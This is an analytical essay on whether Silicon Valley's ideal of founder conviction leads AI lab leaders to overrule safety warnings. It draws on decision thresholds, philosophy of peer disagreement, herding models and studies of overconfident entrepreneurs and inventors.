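# Founder conviction and missed safety warnings in AI labs

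## The founder ideal of persisting against dissent

Founder conviction is a founder's willingness to stick to a plan that most informed people think is wrong. Silicon Valley investors prize it, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, spent years teaching it to other founders. He and a few other executives now decide when to release powerful AI systems, sometimes over the objections of their own safety staff. Does teaching founders to persist despite objections make AI labs worse at noticing when they are wrong about safety?

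OpenAI exists because its founders disregarded most of their field, and a founder who gave way to every objection would build nothing. But a safety objection sounds much like the objections a chief executive has learned to discount, because in both cases an informed person tells him that his plan is bad. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI, partly because more of its internal business has become public than that of its rivals, so a long list of OpenAI cases does not show that it is the worst lab.

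### What the ideal asks of a founder

The best-known statement of the ideal is a question that Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and Facebook's first outside investor, asks job candidates: "What important truth do very few people agree with you on?" In *Zero to One* (2014), he explains why most answers fail. It may be true that the school system is broken, but plenty of people already think so, and "There is no God" only takes a side in a familiar debate. A good answer names something most people believe and asserts the opposite. Thiel thinks the question is hard partly because school teaches what people already agree on, and partly because candidates must say something they know to be unpopular. He thinks courage is rarer than genius. According to *Notes Essays—Peter Thiel’s CS183* (2012), he also gave a Stanford class a business version of the question: what valuable company is nobody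 building?

The founder ideal of persisting against dissent is a form of contrarian conviction, which means acting on a belief that most informed people reject. Paul Graham co-founded Y Combinator, which funds and coaches very young companies, and has probably watched more founders attempt this than almost anyone. In *Black Swan Farming*, Graham (2012) writes that the most successful founders tend to work on ideas whose merit few others can see, which is "not that far from a description of insanity" until the results come in.

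Altman put the advice more strongly in January 2019, when he was Y Combinator's president. The second of thirteen recommendations in his blog post *How To Be Successful* (2019) is to have "almost too much self-belief". He writes that the most successful people he knows believe in themselves "almost to the point of delusion", and that without self-belief it is hard to let yourself hold contrarian ideas, which create most of the value. His benchmark is the look of absolute certainty on Elon Musk's face when Musk talked about sending large rockets to Mars during a tour of the SpaceX factory. Altman adds that people who vow to keep going until a thing works, and mean it, almost always succeed. However, founders who kept going and failed are less likely to be noticed.

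Four days after that post, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Altman which fictional characters he would fund. Altman chose Luke Skywalker, who leaves his teacher before finishing his training. "You go off before the world thinks you're ready," he said on Cowen's podcast, and he called this the sign of a great founder (*Sam Altman on Loving Community, Hating Coworking, and the Hunt for Talent*, 2019).

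### Why investors pay for unpopular ideas

The advice makes more sense given the economics of venture capital, the business of buying shares in young companies. Most of those companies fail or return little, and a very few pay for the rest. When Graham wrote in 2012, the companies Y Combinator had funded were worth about $10 billion together, and two of them, the file-storage service Dropbox and the home-rental site Airbnb, accounted for roughly three quarters of that. Nautilus, in *The Marvelous Bad Ideas That Are Worth Billions*, put the number of companies at around 500, so 0.4% of the investments produced most of the value. An early investor in Twitter described a similar pattern across startups generally in Stanford eCorner's *Dare to Do Legendary Things* (2024), telling students that in a typical year there are more than 10,000 startups and ten of them create 97% of the exit value,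 meaning the value of the owners' shares when a company is sold or goes public.

Graham's arithmetic shows how many mistakes such a business can absorb. A big winner might return 10,000 times the investment. An investor who puts one dollar into that company and one dollar into each of a thousand others that return nothing spends $1,001 and ends up with $10,000, about ten times as much. Each failure loses the investor only a dollar, so the far more expensive mistake is to turn down the winner, which provides nearly all the return.

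Graham also argues that competitors would already be pursuing any obviously good idea, so the big winners tend to be among ideas that look bad. He recalls that Facebook sounded lame to him at first. Thiel once illustrated this for Y Combinator's founders with two overlapping circles, "seems like a bad idea" and "is a good idea", with startups belonging in the overlap. Admirers of the ideal less often quote the caution Graham draws from the same diagram, that the vast majority of ideas that seem bad are bad. Investors can therefore use unpopularity to decide where to look, but not as evidence that a particular idea is right.

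Investors then select for temperament. In another blog post, on startup investing, Altman lists "high-conviction, and willing to be misunderstood" among the traits he wants, and notes that the successful founders he has funded believed they were certain to succeed eventually. He thinks the most important way investors can help founders is to make them more ambitious and surer of themselves, although he would also speak up, unasked, when he felt confident that they were about to make a big mistake. This approach suits an investor who holds hundreds of stakes and can lose no more than he put in. A founder has only one company, and whether the approach still makes sense when the losses fall on the public is a separate question.

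### The limits its authors set

None of these men recommends disagreement for its own sake. Thiel advises readers of his book to think for themselves rather than oppose the crowd, in a line that Fore (2026) quotes in *Sam Altman reveals the investing advice billionaire Peter Thiel gave him*. In Stanford eCorner's *When to Be Contrarian* (2024), Altman joked that someone who predicted seventeen of the last two recessions was contrarian and was wrong fifteen times. He told the students that the group is usually right, and that the most value lies in the cases where it is wrong.

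In his 2019 advice on self-belief, Altman also writes that it must be balanced with self-awareness. He says he used to hate and avoid criticism, but now tries to listen to it as if it were true and then decide whether to act on it. In Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024), he was asked for his most dangerous weakness and named a bias in favour of technology. He said this outlook had mostly served him well and so had received a lot of encouragement, but that when it was wrong it had been "pretty bad for a lot of people".

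Graham (2024) gives the most detailed account of this ideal's limit in *The Right Kind of Stubborn*, which separates persistent people, who hold to a goal, from obstinate people, who hold to their ideas about how to reach it. He pictures a decision tree with the choice of problem at the top and the ways of solving it on the branches below. Persistent founders keep the problem but abandon a branch once its expected value drops far enough. Obstinate founders refuse to give up anything, and cling hardest to their first ideas, which they formed when they knew least. His model of persistence is the Collison brothers, who founded the payments company Stripe. He writes that when someone points out a problem, they listen "with an almost predatory intensity" because they want to know if something is wrong, whereas obstinate people stop paying attention.

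This distinction may be hard to apply before the outcome is known. Graham himself considers whether people do the same thing in both cases, and others call it persistence when it works and obstinacy when it doesn't. He concludes that the behaviour really differs, but his evidence is the impression that determined people made on him in conversation. He concedes that whether they seemed right was part of that impression, and the Collisons had succeeded long before he wrote. Part of the test does work in advance, because a colleague can see whether a founder asks questions about an objection and whether the founder's plans ever change after one.

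The harder part for an AI lab is separating the goal from the means. If the goal is AI that benefits everyone, a launch date is a means, and a persistent founder should give it up easily. If the goal is to get there first, the launch date is much closer to the goal itself. An objection that nobody should build the system yet challenges the goal directly, and Graham tolerates a good deal of irrationality about goals. He writes that persistent people often choose their problem because they love it, and that this does no harm in his experience, which is with startups.

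A footnote to the same essay gives leaders another reason to discount their staff. If subordinates are overcautious, their estimates all err in the same direction, so a leader who mindlessly pushes ahead in every borderline case will usually be right. This reasoning is sound if the staff are in fact overcautious, but to know that, a leader needs a record of what they predicted and what then happened. Without one, any leader can tell himself that his staff worry too much.

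In Y Combinator's interview *How To Build The Future* (2024), Altman said conviction is "great until the moment you have data" and criticised people who hold on past that moment, though he also described a long stretch in which a founder has to act with no data at all. His rule is better than Graham's in one respect, because outsiders can check it. But it depends on being able to get data without serious harm. OpenAI could test its belief in larger models by training one and measuring it, whereas for some safety questions the first clear data may come from an accident.

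### From Y Combinator to OpenAI

The ideal reached AI labs through people, which is easiest to trace at OpenAI. Altman joined Y Combinator's first group of founders in 2005, while a student at Stanford, with a location-sharing company called Loopt. Graham later recruited him to run Y Combinator, which he did from 2014 to 2019, and he co-founded OpenAI in 2015. Thiel was the largest outside investor in Altman's first venture fund. As Fore reports, Altman said in the summer of 2026 that he had learned from Graham and Thiel that the best investments are almost never the popular ones.

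Altman and his co-founders applied the lesson to research when they announced that they would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any cognitive task at least as well as a person. Most of the field thought the aim absurd. Altman says in The Singju Post's transcript *The Future of OpenAI, ChatGPT’s Origins, and Building AI Hardware* (2025) that 99% of the world thought them crazy, but that the other 1% included many able people who had nowhere else to go. He said in the Y Combinator interview that the derision of established researchers struck him as "a really good sign". With less money than their rival DeepMind, the founders concentrated on one bet, making neural networks larger, and he called that "totally the right startup takeaway".

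In the same conversation, one speaker, apparently Y Combinator's chief executive Garry Tan, gives the ideal in its simplest form. He says that when the world pushes back and the pushback makes no sense to you, you should go ahead anyway, and the other speaker agrees. This rule leaves the founder to judge whether an objection makes sense. Recruiting may compound the problem. If a lab gathers people around a belief that experts reject, and the belief turns out to be right, its staff have good reason to doubt experts. This is an inference, not a finding. OpenAI also hired many people because they worried about the technology.

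Working habits also reflected the ideal. Startups commonly release a rough product and improve it in response to users' complaints. AI companies have a version of this called iterative deployment, in which they release a system early and correct faults as use reveals them. Altman combined the two ideas at Stanford in 2024, telling students that it is important to "ship early and often" and that OpenAI believes in iterative deployment. He called ChatGPT "mildly embarrassing at best". Lui's *Sam Altman on self-belief and willfulness* reprints a later list of Altman's lessons, one of which is that it is usually fine to be wrong if you iterate quickly.

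OpenAI defends iterative deployment on safety grounds. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) argues that AI progress is gradual, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and that early release gives society time to adapt. The company acknowledges that some future risks may be unacceptable, in which case it might limit a system to trusted users or secure settings. It also promises to test systems before release and invites feedback from people who disagree with it. Altman told the Stanford students that iterative deployment might one day stop being a good strategy.

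Iterative deployment can curb excessive conviction, because it produces data that are supposed to settle disagreements. But Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan (2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*) that it works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor, whereas OpenAI's new systems may differ a great deal from the old. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected that the company's statement treats concerns as alarmist unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that otherwise the rule is to "just keep shipping". OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, argues in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about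 safety and alignment”* that, contrary to OpenAI's view, uncertainty about a possible catastrophe is a reason to wait.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026. In an essay quoted by TechCrunch (2026), he wrote that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures". According to Wallstreetcn's Chinese version of the essay, he traced the reliance on trial and error to Silicon Valley's confidence that it can solve any problem. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

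Brundage's complaint is the most directly relevant to dissent. A warning before a launch is a prediction, and a company that learns mainly from use will tend to give it less weight than the faults users find afterwards. An employee who objects before the launch may find that the only proof her managers would accept is damage that hasn't happened yet.

### Terms for disagreement and error

In research on people and organisations, overconfidence means overrating one's ability or rank, or being more certain than the facts support. A founder may overestimate how well he can do a task, wrongly think himself a better judge than his rivals, or feel 95% sure of forecasts that come true 60% of the time. A person can make one of these errors without the others, and researchers measure them separately. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one chose it.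 Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that speaking up will not bring punishment; it does not refer to product safety. A founder-led company is run by someone who started it, as OpenAI is by Altman.

Dissent here means that someone inside an organisation, or someone it appointed to advise it, openly disagrees with one of its decisions. The term excludes critics on social media and employees who keep their doubts to themselves.

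Overruled objections and ignored warnings are both on record. An objection is overruled if it reached the people deciding and they went ahead anyway, while a warning is ignored if it got no answer or led to no change. Suppose a tester writes that a model needs two more weeks of checks. If the chief executive reads her memo, weighs it against the launch date and launches, he has overruled her. If the memo sits in a queue, or a manager thanks her and nothing further happens, the company has ignored her.

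Contrarian conviction can explain the first case directly, because someone with authority heard the argument and backed his own judgement. The second may have nothing to do with conviction. Perhaps the manager was too busy, or nobody was responsible for replying. A founder's manner can still contribute if staff learn from it that he does not want bad news, but an unanswered memo is not enough to show this. Neither label means that the tester was right. Some warnings are false alarms, and on the day of the launch the chief executive may have no sure way to tell which ones.

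## When a leader should give way to a dissenter

A chief executive can decide what to do about a warning without knowing whether it is true. Suppose that going ahead gains an amount G if the warning is false and loses an amount L if it is true, while stopping gains and loses nothing. If p is the chance that the warning is true, going ahead is worth (1 − p) × G − p × L on average. That is above zero only when

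p < G / (G + L).

The fraction on the right is the leader's limit. He should give way once the chance that the dissenter is right rises above it, and go ahead until then. The numbers in this section's worked examples are invented.

### How the stakes set the limit

Suppose a startup's bet gains G = 50 if the critics are wrong and loses L = 1 if they are right. The founder should go ahead unless he thinks the chance that they are right is above 50/51, or 98%. Venture investing works this way because one success pays for many failures. For a safety decision, suppose G is 1 and L is 200. The limit is then 1/201, or about 0.5%, so the leader should stop even if he thinks the warning has only about a 1% chance of being right.

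"She is probably wrong" is therefore a good enough answer to an objection in the first case but a poor one in the second. A leader can be right that the warning is probably false and still be wrong to go ahead.

The choice is also usually between launching now and launching later. If a tester asks for two more weeks of checks, G is only what the company gains by not waiting. If waiting would reduce the startup's gain from 50 to 49, and the checks would reliably find the fault, the limit drops from 98% to 50%, although the possible loss has not changed. The rule also uses averages, which suit someone who will make many such bets. After a loss that ends the company, or worse, there are no later bets to make up for it, which is a reason to set the limit even lower.

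### What warnings and silence are worth

The rule needs a value for p. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, provides one based on how common faults are and how well staff detect them. Suppose 2% of 2,000 launches, or 40, have a serious fault. Staff correctly warn of 60% of these, or 24, and raise false alarms on 10% of the 1,960 sound launches, or 196. Only 24 of their 220 warnings are right, so a warning raises the chance of a fault from 2% to about 11%.

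With the same staff and evidence, a leader following the startup's rule would overrule that warning because 11% is far below 98%, but a leader following the safety rule would heed it because 11% is more than twenty times the limit.

These staff are wrong about eight times out of nine, so by that figure alone they fit Graham's footnote about overcautious subordinates. A leader who always pushed ahead would usually be right, but when safety is at stake he would lose far more than he gained. Of the 220 launches with warnings, he would gain a total of 196 from those where the warning was wrong and lose 4,800 from the 24 where it was right, at 200 each.

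At those stakes, a lack of warnings is also not enough to justify a launch, and the leader needs positive evidence that the system is safe. The starting risk is 2%, four times the 0.5% limit. When the staff raise no warning, 16 of 1,780 launches still have a fault, a risk of 0.9%. The staff would have to catch about 78% of real faults, with no more false alarms, to bring the risk in these cases below the limit.

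Now suppose the staff come to expect that nobody will listen. Speaking up uses up their time and goodwill, so they warn of only 15% of real faults and raise false alarms about only 2.5% of sound launches.

| Out of 2,000 launches | Staff expect a hearing | Staff expect to be ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 24 | 6 |
| False alarms | 196 | 49 |
| Chance of a fault after a warning | 11% | 11% |
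| Faults that pass in silence | 16 of 40 (40%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| Chance of a fault after silence | 0.9% | 1.7% |

A warning is as informative as before, because true and false warnings have both fallen by three quarters. But silence is now barely reassuring, since it lowers the risk only from 2% to 1.7%. The leader may not notice, because 11% of warnings still come true and he sees far fewer false alarms. The damage appears only in faults that nobody reported, so after each one he has to ask whether anyone had suspected it.

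Staff may hold back true and false warnings at different rates. The warnings that remain will be more reliable if fear silences the least certain people first, and less reliable if only habitual objectors keep talking. In both cases more faults go unreported, whether the leader listens badly by temperament or because power makes people worse listeners, as some experiments suggest.

### Disagreement between equals

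So far we have treated the staff like an instrument with a known error rate. But in a real dispute, the chief executive and the tester may have studied the same results and each think the other has misread them. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it.

Adam Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that peers should give each other's conclusions the same weight as their own. He imagines two friends, equally good judges of horse races, who disagree about which horse won. If one of them were entitled to be 70% sure that he was right, the disagreement would give him some evidence that he was the better judge. After many such disagreements, he could be almost certain of it without ever learning any race's result. Elga finds this absurd and concludes that each friend should think himself 50% likely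 to be right.

One objection to giving both answers equal weight is that some answers are too silly to deserve it. Suppose you and a friend split a modest restaurant bill, and you get $28 each while your friend gets $280. Elga replies that your confidence should depend on how likely you would have thought you were to be right before working through the problem, given the circumstances of the disagreement. One circumstance is that your friend's answer strikes you as insane, and people are usually right about that with restaurant bills. But if your friend finds your answer equally insane, and such disagreements have gone each way about half the time, you have no advantage. A chief executive who finds a warning ridiculous could ask how earlier warnings he found ridiculous turned out.

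Elga's view demands less of a founder than it first appears to. Clever friends disagree about every controversial question, but Elga argues that they rarely count one another as peers on such questions, so they need not suspend judgment on all of them. In his example, Ann disagrees with her friend Beth about abortion and also thinks Beth is wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Even after setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, Ann expects Beth to get it wrong. If Beth has been wrong often enough on related matters, Ann should become *more* confident when Beth disagrees.

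A founder can easily put his safety staff in Beth's position. If he thinks they were wrong about how fast AI would advance and about the danger of the last model, he can discount their warning about the next one and still follow Elga's rule. Elga says he has no substantive answer to how we should rate an adviser's competence, which is most of what a founder and his safety staff disagree about.

Thomas Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects giving both opinions equal weight, even between true peers. If you put the chance of a claim at 20%, I put it at 80%, and the evidence supports 20%, equal weight moves us both to 50%, regardless of which of us read the evidence correctly. In another of his cases, the evidence supports 30%, but two peers misread it as 70% and 90%. On the equal-weight view, once they compare estimates, it becomes reasonable for both to believe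 80%. This case resembles a company whose founders recruited people who already shared their beliefs.

Kelly would instead count both the original evidence and the fact that a competent person read it differently. He imagines a mathematician who finds a sound proof and shows it to her colleagues one by one, and each independently declares it faulty. She should become less certain even though she is right, because she knows that she can make mistakes and cannot be sure that this isn't one. On this view, a founder who has read the evidence correctly may hold his ground more firmly than Elga allows. But he cannot rely on feeling certain, since Kelly accepts that bad reasoning can feel just like good reasoning. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* calls Kelly's challenge ingenious but holds that equal weight, or something close to it, must be correct.

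For many safety decisions, the leader does not need to settle exactly how much weight a peer's opinion deserves. Suppose he puts the chance of a disaster at 0.1% and the tester puts it at 20%. Elga's equal weight view, taken as a simple average, gives about 10%. Even if the leader gives her opinion only 3% of the weight, he gets 0.7%, which is above the safety limit of 0.5%. He can go ahead only if he gives it about 2% or less. At the startup's stakes, where the limit is 98%, both estimates are far below the limit, so he may go ahead on any of these views. The weight given to a peer affects the decision only when the limit lies between the two estimates.

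Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a broader case against deference in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He criticizes what he calls modest epistemology, a reluctance to rely on one's own understanding of how things work when others disagree. A modest person reasons that many people wrongly believe they think better than average, so he should assume he is no better than the rest of that group. Yudkowsky replies that many sleeping people wrongly believe they are awake, so by the same reasoning, someone who is wide awake should put the chance that he is dreaming at about one in three. He thinks the mistake is to ignore the details that distinguish one's own case.

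He recommends spending most of one's time on the question itself and less on who is reliable, while keeping track of who turns out to be right. He describes a case in which he should have listened to a colleague, Anna Salamon. He wanted to write a careful script for teaching people to ignore sunk costs, meaning time or money already spent, while she wanted to improvise a session with volunteers. He explained his reasons, and she understood them but still disagreed. He went ahead, and after about two months of work the script failed. He concluded that Salamon could be right even when his usual way of judging whom to trust favoured himself. From then on he hesitated to overrule her, especially after she had heard him out.

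A useful test for a chief executive is whether the dissenter can state his case accurately. Someone who has not heard his case may object only because she lacks information. If she can state it accurately and still objects, he can no longer rely on that explanation, which is the easiest one for her being wrong.

### How stubborn people help a group

Elga, Kelly and Yudkowsky ask what one person should believe, but a group may do better if some of its members are more stubborn than their evidence justifies. Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) gives the example of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could move the continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few others kept working on the idea. Kitcher argues that science was better off because du Toit persisted, even if he was irrational to do so.

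Kitcher makes the point precisely with a group of N chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule by two methods. With n chemists at work on it, a method succeeds with probability p × (1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its chance of success with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly extra people help. To keep the algebra simple he assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed. If p₁ and p₂ are the values for the better and worse methods, the best number to assign to the better one is

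n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

With 20 chemists, k at 0.2, and the two methods at 60% and 30%, the group has a 58.9% chance of success if everyone sensibly chooses the better method. Under the formula, about 12 work on the better method and 8 on the worse one, which raises the chance to 78.5%. Those eight know their method is less promising, but the group gains because they would have added little to the better one.

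Kitcher separates believing a theory from pursuing it. OpenAI's founders could have tested larger neural networks without being sure they would work, and the field would have learned the same thing. Conviction may keep people working on an unpopular project, but the field benefits from their work.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied how groups abandon good ideas too early. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach, and persuaded most of his field that bacteria could not cause ulcers. He had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Two researchers later showed that it causes most ulcers, and they received a Nobel Prize in 2005. Zollman modelled such episodes as a choice between two slot machines with unknown odds. Each scientist plays the machine that looks better, sees some colleagues' results,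 and updates her beliefs. If every scientist sees all the results, an unlucky early run can turn the whole group away from the better machine. Some scientists keep playing it for longer if they see fewer results or start with extreme beliefs.

But when Zollman gave scientists both extreme beliefs and little information about one another's results, they never converged on the truth, so disagreement helped only if it eventually ended. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that having fewer connections between scientists is an advantage in these models only at some parameter values. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that whatever keeps scientists pursuing different theories can also delay agreement on one that works.

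The closest model to the startup world comes from the economics of herding. People decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each has a private clue and can see earlier people's choices, but not their clues. If the first two adopt, the third should adopt too, even if her own clue points the other way. Her choice then reveals nothing about her clue, so the fourth person is in the same position, and everyone after that follows the first two. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) gives a formula for how often the line settles on the right choice. If each clue is right 70% of the time, the line is right only about 75% of the time, however long it grows.

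Bernardo and Welch (2001), in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, model herds that include overconfident people, who ignore the herd and so reveal what they know. Suppose the second person slightly overrates her own clue. When her clue conflicts with the first person's choice, she follows the clue, where a well-calibrated person would toss a coin. Everyone after her can then infer both clues from the first two choices, which raises the line's accuracy in the 70% example from about 75% to 81%. But overconfident people also make more mistakes and "die more frequently", so the best number of them balances the information they reveal against how many of them fail.

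The degree of stubbornness also matters. *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2023) analyses people who underrate the quality of others' information. It finds that mild condescension of this kind helps the group but harms the condescending person. The paper uses a number, α, which is higher when very strong clues are rarer. If people overestimate others' α by less than 1, the expected number of wrong choices stays finite even in an endless line of people. If they overestimate it by 1 or more, they trust themselves so much that the group never settles on a choice. If they underestimate it, the group may settle permanently on the wrong choice.

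This research supports stubborn dissenters inside a lab at least as much as stubborn founders. A founder who defies his industry adds information that it lacked. Once he runs a company, though, others usually follow him, and the employee who objects adds the missing information. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* notes that judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from most junior to most senior, which limited the influence of the most senior. A chief executive who opens a launch meeting by saying that he favours launching increases his influence over those who speak after him.

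### When one actor's error harms everyone

In all these models, the people who choose badly suffer the consequences themselves, so a group can tolerate many overconfident members. Kitcher's chemists waste their own time on the wrong method, and he assumes that everyone can recognise a wrong answer. Bernardo and Welch's entrepreneurs fail, while those who come after them survive and learn from the failure. In Arieli and colleagues' model, each person's payoff depends only on his own choice.

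A dangerous AI system could harm even people who had decided not to build it, and the risk grows with the number of labs deciding independently. Suppose ten labs can each release a system that is in fact too dangerous, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the labs that judged correctly could still suffer from the mistake. Other labs can learn from the boldest lab's experiment if its mistakes are harmless to them, but if they aren't, that lab is in effect deciding for everyone.

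Either of the two limits can apply to the same launch, depending on whose losses the leader counts. Suppose a company gains 50 if its system is sound and loses 1 if it is faulty, while the fault costs the public 9,999. The company's limit is 98%, the same as the startup's, if it counts only its own loss, but 0.5% if it counts the full 10,000. An investor who asks only what he himself can lose will therefore get the wrong limit, even if his arithmetic is correct.

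The public may also gain from a release. If a system would speed up medicine, or if, as OpenAI argues, early release helps society prepare for stronger systems, then G is larger than the company's profit and the limit rises. A lab can also argue that stopping would prevent little of the loss because a rival will release something just as dangerous anyway. This is a legitimate reason to lower L, but only by the share of the harm that would happen regardless. The argument also depends on a guess about the rival, which may be justifying its own launch by making the same guess about the lab.

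## How founders' confidence holds up when tested

The limits in the last section only help leaders who can judge how likely they are to be wrong. Researchers have compared founders' estimates with how similar businesses performed, and followed inventors who paid for an expert opinion and then ignored it. Almost all of this research is about whether a business will make money, so it bears on safety only indirectly.

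### Founders' estimates of their own odds

For *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) surveyed 2,994 members of an American small-business association who had recently become owners. Most had started their business, about 30% had bought it, and nearly half were in retail. The researchers asked owners for the odds, out of ten, that their own business would succeed, and then for the odds that "any business like yours" would.

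On average, the owners rated their own chances at 8.1 out of ten and those of similar businesses at 5.9. A third gave themselves ten out of ten. Most owners (68%) thought their chances were better than those of similar businesses, and only 5% thought they were worse. Earlier studies suggested that between 50% and 71% of businesses close or change hands within five years.

Owners rated their own odds of success higher than those of businesses like theirs, and that gap is better evidence of overconfidence than the 8.1 alone. The 8.1 is hard to compare with survival figures because the survey did not define success, and those figures count a profitable sale as a change of ownership. But the sample looked broadly typical of American small business, and typical owners cannot, on average, have better odds than businesses like theirs.

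The owners' confidence was also almost unrelated to how well prepared they were. Cooper and colleagues looked at nine factors that earlier research had linked to success, including education, experience, partners and starting capital. Together these explained about 1% of the variation in the odds of success that owners gave themselves.

The owners had already committed to their businesses when they answered. Half had invested $20,000 or more, and the typical owner worked at least 60 hours a week. Cooper and colleagues suspect that people exaggerate the merits of a choice once they have made it. If so, some of the owners' confidence resulted from the decision. The study had no comparison group of employees, and this stage of it did not track which businesses survived.

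In their review of the field, *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship*, Åstebro, Herz and colleagues (2014) point out that such answers do not show whether an owner overrates his ability, overrates his rank or is simply an optimist, someone who expects things to turn out well even when he cannot control them.

### Competing with other confident people

Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested for one of these errors, overrating one's rank, in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). They had groups of students decide, over many rounds, whether to enter a market with room for a fixed number of winners. The highest-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. If there is room for four winners and nine people enter, the winners share $50 and the five losers lose $50 in total, so the average entrant breaks even. With a tenth entrant, the average entrant loses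 money.

In some rounds the experimenters assigned ranks at random, and in others they used scores on a trivia quiz. Significantly more students entered the market when the quiz decided the ranks. The students also correctly predicted that too many people would enter in the quiz rounds. So they went in knowing the market would be crowded, because each expected to beat the others.

The crowding was worse when the recruiters had said in advance that people good at trivia could earn more. This attracted students who thought they were good at trivia, but they failed to allow for how good the others would be. Camerer and Lovallo called this reference group neglect. Collins explains in *Overconfidence* that the students seemed to overlook that the others had signed up for the same reason. An AI founder who thinks he should build a dangerous system before a less careful rival does may be making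 the same mistake, since the rival may think the same of him.

Later experiments found limits to this result. Collins reports that Moore and colleagues found excess entry only into industries that looked easy, while too few people entered those that looked hard. Artificial general intelligence looked very hard in 2015, so this error alone would not explain why anyone founded a company to build it. Åstebro and colleagues describe a study of 700 heads of Chinese firms and 200 other people. The business heads were more willing to enter contests of skill but did not overrate their performance any more than the others did, so they may simply have liked competing.

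### Inventors who ignored advice to stop

The closest measured equivalent to a founder persisting against expert dissent comes from the Canadian Industrial Innovation Centre in Waterloo, Ontario, which assesses ideas for independent inventors. *Commercializing Inventions* (Cummer, 1998), by the centre's chief executive, describes the process. An analyst rated each idea on a set of factors, eventually 37, such as technical feasibility, demand and production cost, and wrote a report explaining the verdict. The inventor's fee had risen from C$50 to C$345, and a government grant covered the rest of the cost. Because the inventors had asked and paid for criticism, they were probably more willing to listen than a chief executive who receives an unwelcome memo.

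The advice was informative. In *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, Åstebro and Koehler compared the centre's forecasts for 559 ideas with their outcomes and found that the centre had ranked the ideas accurately by their chance of reaching the market. Åstebro and Simons (2003) explain in *Innovation Exit* that analysts recorded the ratings before the outcomes, on average about two years before launch, so hindsight could not have influenced them.

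In 1996, researchers led by Thomas Åstebro, then at the University of Waterloo, telephoned 1,095 inventors who had used the service between 1977 and 1993. Cummer gives the results by rating.

| Centre's rating | Inventors | Followed the advice | Ever sold the invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended for development | 24 | 91% | 25% |
| May go forward, depending on more data | 45 | 83% | 11% |
| Recommended, but returns likely modest | 204 | 79% | 16% |
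| Doubtful, further development not recommended | 657 | 49% | 4% |
| Strongly advised to stop | 163 | 59% | 2% |

The centre advised three quarters of the inventors to stop, and about half of those carried on. Only 30 of the people who got this advice ever sold anything. Cummer concludes that those who carried on clearly should have stopped.

The table makes persistence look somewhat worse than it was, because about half the inventors in the bottom two rows took the advice and gave up, which left them little chance of selling anything. If all 30 sellers came from the roughly 400 who carried on, about 7% of the persistent inventors reached the market, compared with about 4% of all the inventors in those rows. The same calculation for inventors with favourable ratings gives about 20%, so the experts could tell better ideas from worse ones.

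Most inventors who made sales still lost money. In *The Return to Independent Invention*, Åstebro (2003) examined 1,091 inventions, of which 75 reached the market. Of these, 60% had negative returns, while six had returns above 1,400%. Åstebro and Simons put the median return at −7%. An investor with a share in all 1,091 inventions would have earned an average of 11.4%, more than from a safe investment but less than from early-stage venture capital over the long run. As with Y Combinator's companies, a few large returns made up for the many losses, but an inventor with only one idea could not spread the risk this way. Åstebro and colleagues report that further effort had little or no value for inventors who continued after being advised to stop.

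Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza (2007), in *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit*, found that 29% of inventors kept spending money after being advised to stop, and 51% kept spending time. To find out why, they compared 820 of the centre's clients with 300 randomly chosen Canadians. They measured overconfidence by asking people to estimate how well they had done on a general-knowledge test and comparing the estimates with the scores. They separately measured optimism, a general expectation that good things will happen.

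The inventors were more optimistic and more overconfident in their judgment than the public, but of these traits, only optimism was linked to persistence. After advice to quit, optimists spent 166% more than pessimists. Earlier spending was also linked to persistence. An inventor who had put in $10,000 before the advice went on to spend another $10,000. In a thesis on the centre's clients, Adomdza (2004) found that the more time people had spent on an invention, the more likely they were to discount the expert's advice.

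The overconfidence result may reflect the test more than the inventors, because someone can be modest about his general knowledge and still be certain about his own invention, such as a new milk container. Åstebro and colleagues similarly criticize the whole field for mostly measuring confidence on subjects unrelated to the business.

The result for past spending looks like escalation of commitment, but at least part of it has less damning explanations. Some inventions are expensive at every stage, and an inventor who has nearly finished needs to spend less to find out whether the invention will sell. If the pattern carries over to AI labs, safety staff will have the most trouble stopping a model just before its launch, when the company has spent most of the money and tests of the finished system are most informative.

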